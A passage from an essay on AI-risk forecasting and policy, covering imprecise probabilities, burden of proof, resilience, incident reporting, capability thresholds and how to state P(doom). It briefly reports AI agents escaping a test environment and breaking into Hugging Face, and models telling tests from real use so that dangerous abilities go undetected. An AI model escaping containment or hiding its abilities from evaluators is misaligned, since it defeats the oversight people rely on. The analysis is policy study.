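Defenders of imprecise probabilities say this is right. They think that when the evidence doesn't favor one probability over others, a person should hold a set of them. Suppose the minister's set for the dangerous future runs from 0.1% to 25%, with the remaining probability split equally between the other two futures. Light rules have the highest expected value at 0.1%, and preparation does at 25%. The strict limit has a lower expected value than preparation throughout the range.

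Greaves considers three ways to turn such a set into a decision.

| Rule | Light rules and preparation | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal: an act is permissible unless some other act is better on every probability in the set | Both permissible | Not permissible |
| Restrictive: an act is permissible only if no other act is better on any probability in the set | Neither permissible | Not permissible |
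| Supervaluational: a verdict is definite only if every probability in the set supports it | Indeterminate | Not permissible |

All three rules exclude the strict limit, so a policy can be ruled out even when the range of probabilities is very wide. They differ over the remaining options. Greaves thinks the liberal rule makes the choice look too easy, as if the minister were a donkey between two equal piles of hay and only had to pick one. A little more hay in one pile would settle the donkey's choice, but if light rules became one point better, the minister would be just as unsure as before. The supervaluational rule captures this discomfort best, though it leaves her with no advice about the two options she cares about.

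Imprecise probabilities also have a drawback, which the philosopher Adam Elga illustrated with two bets. One pays $15 if some event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. The other pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. But the first is a good bet only if the event's probability is below 60%, and the second only if it is above 40%. Someone whose range runs from 10% to 80% may therefore turn down each in turn and miss a certain profit. The usual answer is to judge the bets together, since taking both is better than taking neither whatever the probability. Governments likewise have a reason to review AI policies as a package, because two ministries could each reject half of a plan that would be certain to bring a net benefit.

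*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) keeps precise probabilities and attributes the discomfort to their fragility. A probability is fragile when its holder expects it to move a long way with more evidence or thought. For example, suppose two forecasters estimate a risk from past frequencies. One has seen 25 disasters in 100 cases and the other 1 in 4, so both say 25%. If the next case is a disaster, the first moves to about 26% (26/101) and the second to 40% (2/5).

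This is very close to the difference between Lohn's two experts, and it uses only ordinary probability. Forecasters who dislike triplets could give the same information by stating a probability and how far they expect it to move after a year of research. Others can check that statement, unlike a triplet, by seeing how far the estimate moved.

The two camps therefore differ less in practice than in theory. A Bayesian who says "5%, but it could easily become 0.5% or 30%" and a critic who says "somewhere between 0.5% and 30%" would both want to know whether the decision changes within that range. In the harsher version of the table, it changes at 1.4%. A minister who prefers preparation doesn't have to defend an exact figure such as 5%, but she does have to explain why the skeptics' 0.1% is too low.

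## How much evidence a policy needs before it may act

A minister who wants to restrict AI has to justify the restriction to the companies that will lose sales and the researchers who will lose access to models. If nobody can give a reliable probability of disaster, the decision may depend on whether the burden of proof falls on the people who want the restriction or the people who want to build without it. This question is urgent because proof of the danger could arrive too late to be useful.

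### Reasons the public can check

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues from political philosophy that a liberal democracy may not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. Someone who publishes odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation, because readers can ignore the odds. But people can't ignore a government that forbids the release of an AI model, so the government has to explain the forecast behind its decision, and it can only get that explanation from the forecaster.

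*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, asks for less evidence when less is at stake, as when a government prepares for job losses. It describes three features that make an intervention "extraordinary": restricting an activity before anyone has shown harm, burdening people who would not cause the harm themselves, and relying on emergency powers or executive orders instead of ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger its justification must be. The paper places voluntary testing before release fairly low on this scale.

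They cite encryption as a historical warning. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, arguing that it would help criminals, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

The premise doesn't settle which beliefs people can reasonably reject. After the break-in at Hugging Face, nobody can reasonably deny that AI agents sometimes do things their operators never wanted, though people can still doubt, reasonably, that this will lead to extinction. On these grounds, a government could require companies to contain their agents during testing, but it could not ban the research.

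### Whether inaction needs a justification too

According to the 2024 essay, people who cite high risk estimates to justify restrictions bear the burden of proof, and people who cite low estimates would bear it only if they used them the same way.

Suppose experts put the chance that a new model will help someone start a pandemic at anywhere from 0.01% to 5%. If the government blocks the model, its developer can object that 5% is a guess. But 0.01% is also a guess, so people who never use the model can object if the government allows it, since they would share the risk but not the profit. Narayanan and Kapoor give the developer's objection more weight because the state would be coercing the developer. That difference is real, but protecting people from dangers that others impose on them is one of the main reasons to have a state.

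Existing law assigns the burden of proof differently across fields. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, but a publisher doesn't have to show that a book is harmless. Regulators can defend the rule for drugs by pointing to earlier drugs that injured people. There is no such record of harm for extinction from AI, though one is accumulating for AI-enabled hacking.

Inaction therefore needs justification, but less than action does. A minister who leaves AI developers alone should be able to explain how she would find out if she were wrong and what she could still do about it by then. She doesn't have to prove that the risk is small, but without that explanation she is relying on a forecast that it is low, which needs as much support as a forecast that it is high.

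### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposal partly meets that demand. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and keep working. This means acting before anything goes wrong, but to limit many kinds of damage rather than to prevent one predicted event. They recommend protecting institutions such as the free press, building technical expertise in government, and setting up defenses such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. They expect these measures to help whatever AI becomes, but they don't claim the same for open models.

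They prefer resilience to nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI. A single leaked model or a cheaper training method could undo nonproliferation. They also estimate that it would delay the spread of powerful AI by only a few months, because freely available models are so close behind the best closed ones. Even with AI's help, a biological attacker has to obtain materials, use specialized equipment and acquire practical skills. Governments can build resilience now, for example, by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, which also protects people from attackers who never use AI.

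Cybersecurity is a less comforting case. In May 2026 the Knight Institute essay argued that automated tools had outperformed people at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders had coped by using the same tools. Its authors admitted in September that they had underestimated AI's progress at hacking, which weakens this argument. Defenders still need better software and faster repairs, but delaying a model's release by a few months looks more valuable if they can use that time to fix the flaws it would find.

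Resilience also requires a capable government, because even a policy that would help in every future has no effect if nobody carries it out. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that legislators would have to provide money and many agencies would have to work together, which the US federal government does badly. Restricting a company is easier, since a president can do it with one signature.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, try to work out which preparations a government should make first. They object to ranking risks by likelihood. Britain's risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, even the 0.12% chance that the "skeptical" forecasters gave an AI catastrophe comes to about 1.6 in 100,000 a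 year. That is above the probability cutoff, but a catastrophe expected in 2050 would still be left out because it is too far away. Ranking can also mislead planners when the right kind of disaster is at the top of the list. Pandemic flu topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but planners failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

Mengesha and colleagues instead wrote scenarios in four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They described each class with three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations per class. They then asked what a government would need to be able to do in each scenario. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. If that result holds, a government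 could start building these abilities before settling how likely each disaster is or how much risk to accept.

The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the researchers supplied the ratings themselves, at most two for each. They judged that mobilizing institutions would decisively stop a crisis in just 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use would do so in 32%. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a gap in any one of them would make the whole response fail. General resilience may therefore protect people better against hackers than against a system that its developer can no longer control.

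### When waiting for evidence prevents it from appearing

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a government that demands strong evidence before it regulates may never get it. Companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft corrected the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers even advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court, even if it is only an engineer's email reporting a possible defect.

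Rare disasters leave little evidence until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. But nine successes are weak evidence of safety. If the chance of disaster on each flight had been 10%, there would still have been a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of nine successes in a row.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to check who funds a researcher, but tobacco companies disputed evidence that already existed, while the evidence on extinction from AI is mostly missing. Casper and colleagues' example of the ozone layer fits better, because scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

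They solve this by separating substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that scientific ignorance can justify postponing a ban, but consider it a reason to introduce reporting requirements sooner.

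They propose 15 such measures. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks, and developers would register their most advanced systems with the state. Developers would also commission independent risk assessments, report serious incidents, document their security and shutdown procedures, and monitor systems after release. Whistleblowers would get legal protection, and courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its rivals. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully met nine of these and partly met five. The United States, Britain and Canada had each fully met one, by setting up a government institute.

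A legal duty to report incidents may still produce little evidence, so the rule's wording and enforcement matter as much as its existence. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* uses the Hugging Face break-in to show that Europe's reporting duty has important gaps. It also cites a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems and a June breach of an Australian government health portal to illustrate the risk of underreporting.

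Companies may also fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from its own knowledge. This is a good answer for information about real dangers, but a weaker one for statistics that are easy to misread, since a company that reports every minor failure may look more dangerous than one that hides them. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring all companies to report on the same terms.

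Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with this program less than the two papers' titles suggest. They also support transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and want governments to consider how any policy would affect the supply of evidence. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own, a "speculative" risk because the true risk might be zero and research could help show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. If AI risk is like that, governments have a strong reason to fund the research.

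Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. A government may lock in measures that don't work if it acts early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits for conclusive data. Kapoor and Casper were in the writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, but the report recommends no particular policy.

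The dilemma resembles Collingridge's, with the added danger that a bad early rule can be as hard to remove as the technology itself. In a particular case, however, one error may be easier to undo than the other. A legislature can repeal a reporting requirement that proves useless, and can make repeal easier by giving the requirement an expiry date, but it cannot recover records that companies never kept.

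### What each kind of measure presupposes

The needed reliability of a forecast depends on what the policy costs and how much it could prevent. The pistol example compared a precaution's cost (*c*) with the loss it would prevent (*L*). Most AI policies would prevent only a share of the loss (*s*), so a policy pays for itself if

*p* > *c* / (*L* × *s*)

where *p* is the probability of the disaster. The table assumes a loss of $10 trillion, and all its figures are invented.

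| Measure | Net cost | Share of loss prevented | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and disclosure | $0.1 billion | 1% | 0.1% |
| Resilience | $20 billion, minus $25 billion saved from ordinary attacks | 10% | None |
| Restrictions that begin at a capability threshold | $200 billion, if AI reaches it | 30% | 6.7%, once AI reaches it |
| One-year pause | $1 trillion | 50% | 20% |

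Monitoring and disclosure policies need only a plausible case that they would reveal something useful. *Radical Optionality* likewise bases its case for building government capacity partly on a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years. Resilience measures can be justified without forecasting an AI disaster if they save enough by reducing damage from ordinary threats to cover their cost. That argument requires evidence that the savings are real, and it won't justify some preparations because they protect only against AI.

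People with very different views can agree in advance on a threshold at which restrictions on AI would begin. A skeptic might think there is a 1% chance that AI will ever reach the threshold, and a 10% chance of disaster if it does. The skeptic's overall probability of disaster is only 0.1%, far too low to justify a pause, but a 10% chance is more than enough to justify restrictions once AI reaches the threshold. A worried person who expects that to happen next year can support the same rule.

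A pause or ban needs the most evidence. Its supporters need a fairly reliable estimate of the probability of disaster, evidence that a pause would lower it, and a rough idea of when a pause would do the most good. A pause could raise the risk by letting less careful developers catch up, in which case no probability of disaster would justify it. If the loss were a thousand times as large, a pause would be worthwhile at a probability of only 0.02%. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations because they produce results like this.

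### Capability thresholds

AI companies have adopted threshold rules of their own. A company sets a capability threshold by naming in advance an ability that would make extra safety measures necessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists early policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most of these commitments were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into law.

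Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the threshold at the point where access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. A model that can explain how to make a poison therefore does not cross the threshold if a search engine explains it just as well. Google DeepMind expects to revise its thresholds as AI and society's defenses change. That is sensible, but a company could also raise a threshold because its next model is about to cross it. Publishing the reason for each change and letting an outside body review it would make this harder.

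Mengesha and colleagues describe such tests as "tripwires rather than forecasts", because a company can agree on its response without predicting when it will be needed. But tripwires don't remove the need for forecasts altogether. Suppose a government needs 12 months to prepare for a dangerous level of ability. The trigger has to go off at

Trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(12/*d*)

where *d* is the number of months the ability takes to double. If it doubles every seven months, the trigger can sit at about a third of the dangerous level. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the trigger has to sit at about a tenth. A government that plans for the slower pace and meets the faster one will have six months instead of twelve.

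Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their assumptions when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Two working weeks are 80 hours, and METR put the 50% time horizon at up to 27 hours in November 2026. At the two doubling rates, it would reach 80 hours around May or October 2027. AI that completes only half of such tasks isn't reliable, but a ministry that reviews its plans once a year could be months late in reconsidering its assumptions. Sarma and colleagues would base other decisions on different evidence, such as observed job losses for retraining programs.

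Someone also has to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to Mengesha and colleagues, companies' thresholds differ substantially and outsiders have no reliable way to check them. Climate negotiations show that disagreement about a threshold can itself block action. According to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

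The rule for inconclusive tests therefore decides who bears the burden of proof. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models without proof that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, because testing could not rule it out. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) endorses this approach, calling for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err toward safety when data are scarce. The approach is reasonable when the safeguard is an extra filter on questions about pathogens, but it would be much harder to defend if the response were to withdraw a model that millions of people use.

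### The June 2026 order on access before release

The US government adopted its own threshold in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials must develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement.

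As written, the order depends only on a modest forecast that some models may be unusually good at hacking and that a few weeks of examination would help defenders. When the plan was still a rumor, Narayanan and Kapoor called it a fairly mild intervention. But King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes Senator Bernie Sanders's complaint that a voluntary order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

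In practice, the government has been less mild. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Adam Conner describes the result as a de facto licensing system. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Forcing a company without new legislation to withdraw a model because of what others might do with it has all three features that Narayanan and Kapoor associate with extraordinary intervention.

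The public also can't check the reasons. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that officials finalized the framework in August but did not publish it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train models to pass and attackers could learn what to look for. But that doesn't justify hiding the rules on which companies are covered, what officials may ask of them and how a company can appeal. A strict rule with published reasons could satisfy the demand for public justification better than a voluntary one with secret terms.

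### What forecasters can responsibly say in public

Forecasters who address the public should also give some explanation of their forecasts, even though they don't restrict anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor ask them to describe their process and evidence so that policymakers can judge whether both are good enough for the decision at hand. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply report researchers' combined estimates. A survey can't show which researchers are right, but ignoring it goes too far because it at least shows how much they disagree.

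A useful public forecast makes clear whether it is a possibility, a conditional claim or a probability. It also includes a defined outcome, a deadline, the main evidence, and something that would change the forecaster's mind. The argument of autumn 2026 showed that few public statements about extinction do all of this.

In a tweet that Harford discusses in his October column, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and then put his own probability at more than 10% within a decade. He was describing what a group believes is possible, but the estimate of how likely it is was only his. A reader could easily come away thinking that everyone at Anthropic believes the 10%. To his credit, Hubinger named a definite outcome and a deadline. *Stop talking about p(doom)* points out that "doom" can mean either extinction or a future in which people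 survive but lose control, so two people can give the same number and mean different things by it.

The tweet doesn't explain the 10% or what precautions it assumes. Yudkowsky, who is worried about AI, makes a similar complaint in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He wants probabilities that depend on what people do, and warns that people with the same number may have very different models of the danger. He also thinks the number has become a sort of astrological sign that people feel social pressure to have.

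Harford argues that people make predictions to start conversations, attract attention or build a reputation, and only sometimes to improve decisions. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, became famous partly by advertising his successes, which is a good reason to ask forecasters for their misses as well. Even an accurate forecast may be useless. Harford retells a story about a mainframe maker that carefully predicted the world's total demand for computing power but neglected to ask whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government with a perfectly accurate P(doom) would still not know whether to worry more about escaped agents or engineered viruses.

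He also reports numbers that are easier to compare. The AI systems on the risk dashboard mentioned earlier estimate a less than 0.5% chance that AI will kill about a billion people by 2030, and a less than 5% chance by 2050. Hubinger assigns at least twice that probability to a much worse outcome over a shorter period. Those systems could be wrong, especially about AI, but Hubinger would need to explain why his estimate is so much higher. An employee of a leading AI company who puts the risk at 10% still has a good reason to say so, because a number quickly shows whether a speaker considers the danger negligible or serious.

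Each position in the dispute would have had him put it differently. The wording here is invented.

| Position | What the speaker might say |
|---|---|
| Part of the future is unknowable in principle | "If someone builds a system that can outplan us and it comes into conflict with us, we would probably lose. I can't tell you whether anyone will build it." |
| The probabilities can't justify policy | "I'm worried, but I have no number that a skeptic should accept. Agents broke out of a test this summer, so companies should have to report such incidents." |
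| Ethics should avoid imagined futures | "Let's decide who answers for the break-in before we discuss machines that nobody has built." |
| Ethics can work within the horizon | "If companies test more capable agents with live internet access, escapes become more likely. They can change that now." |
| Forecasting can be improved | "I put extinction from AI by October 2036 at 10%, assuming roughly the present precautions. Here are my reasons, my past forecasts and what would change my mind." |

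The last speaker takes on the most obligations, and listeners can check some of them immediately. Suppose he gives a serious escape by the end of 2027 a 30% chance and says it would raise his estimate from 10% to 20%. If none happens, he has to lower his estimate to (0.10 − 0.3 × 0.20) / 0.7, or about 5.7%. It would be inconsistent to raise his estimate after an escape but not lower it without one, and anyone could point this out in January 2028.

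The five statements are mostly compatible. Only the last gives a probability of extinction, and whether to include one depends partly on what the listener has to decide. A minister considering incident reports can act on the second statement alone. A minister considering a one-year pause will need an estimate of that probability, and she should ask how the forecaster reached it before comparing it with the 20% at which the pause would become worthwhile.
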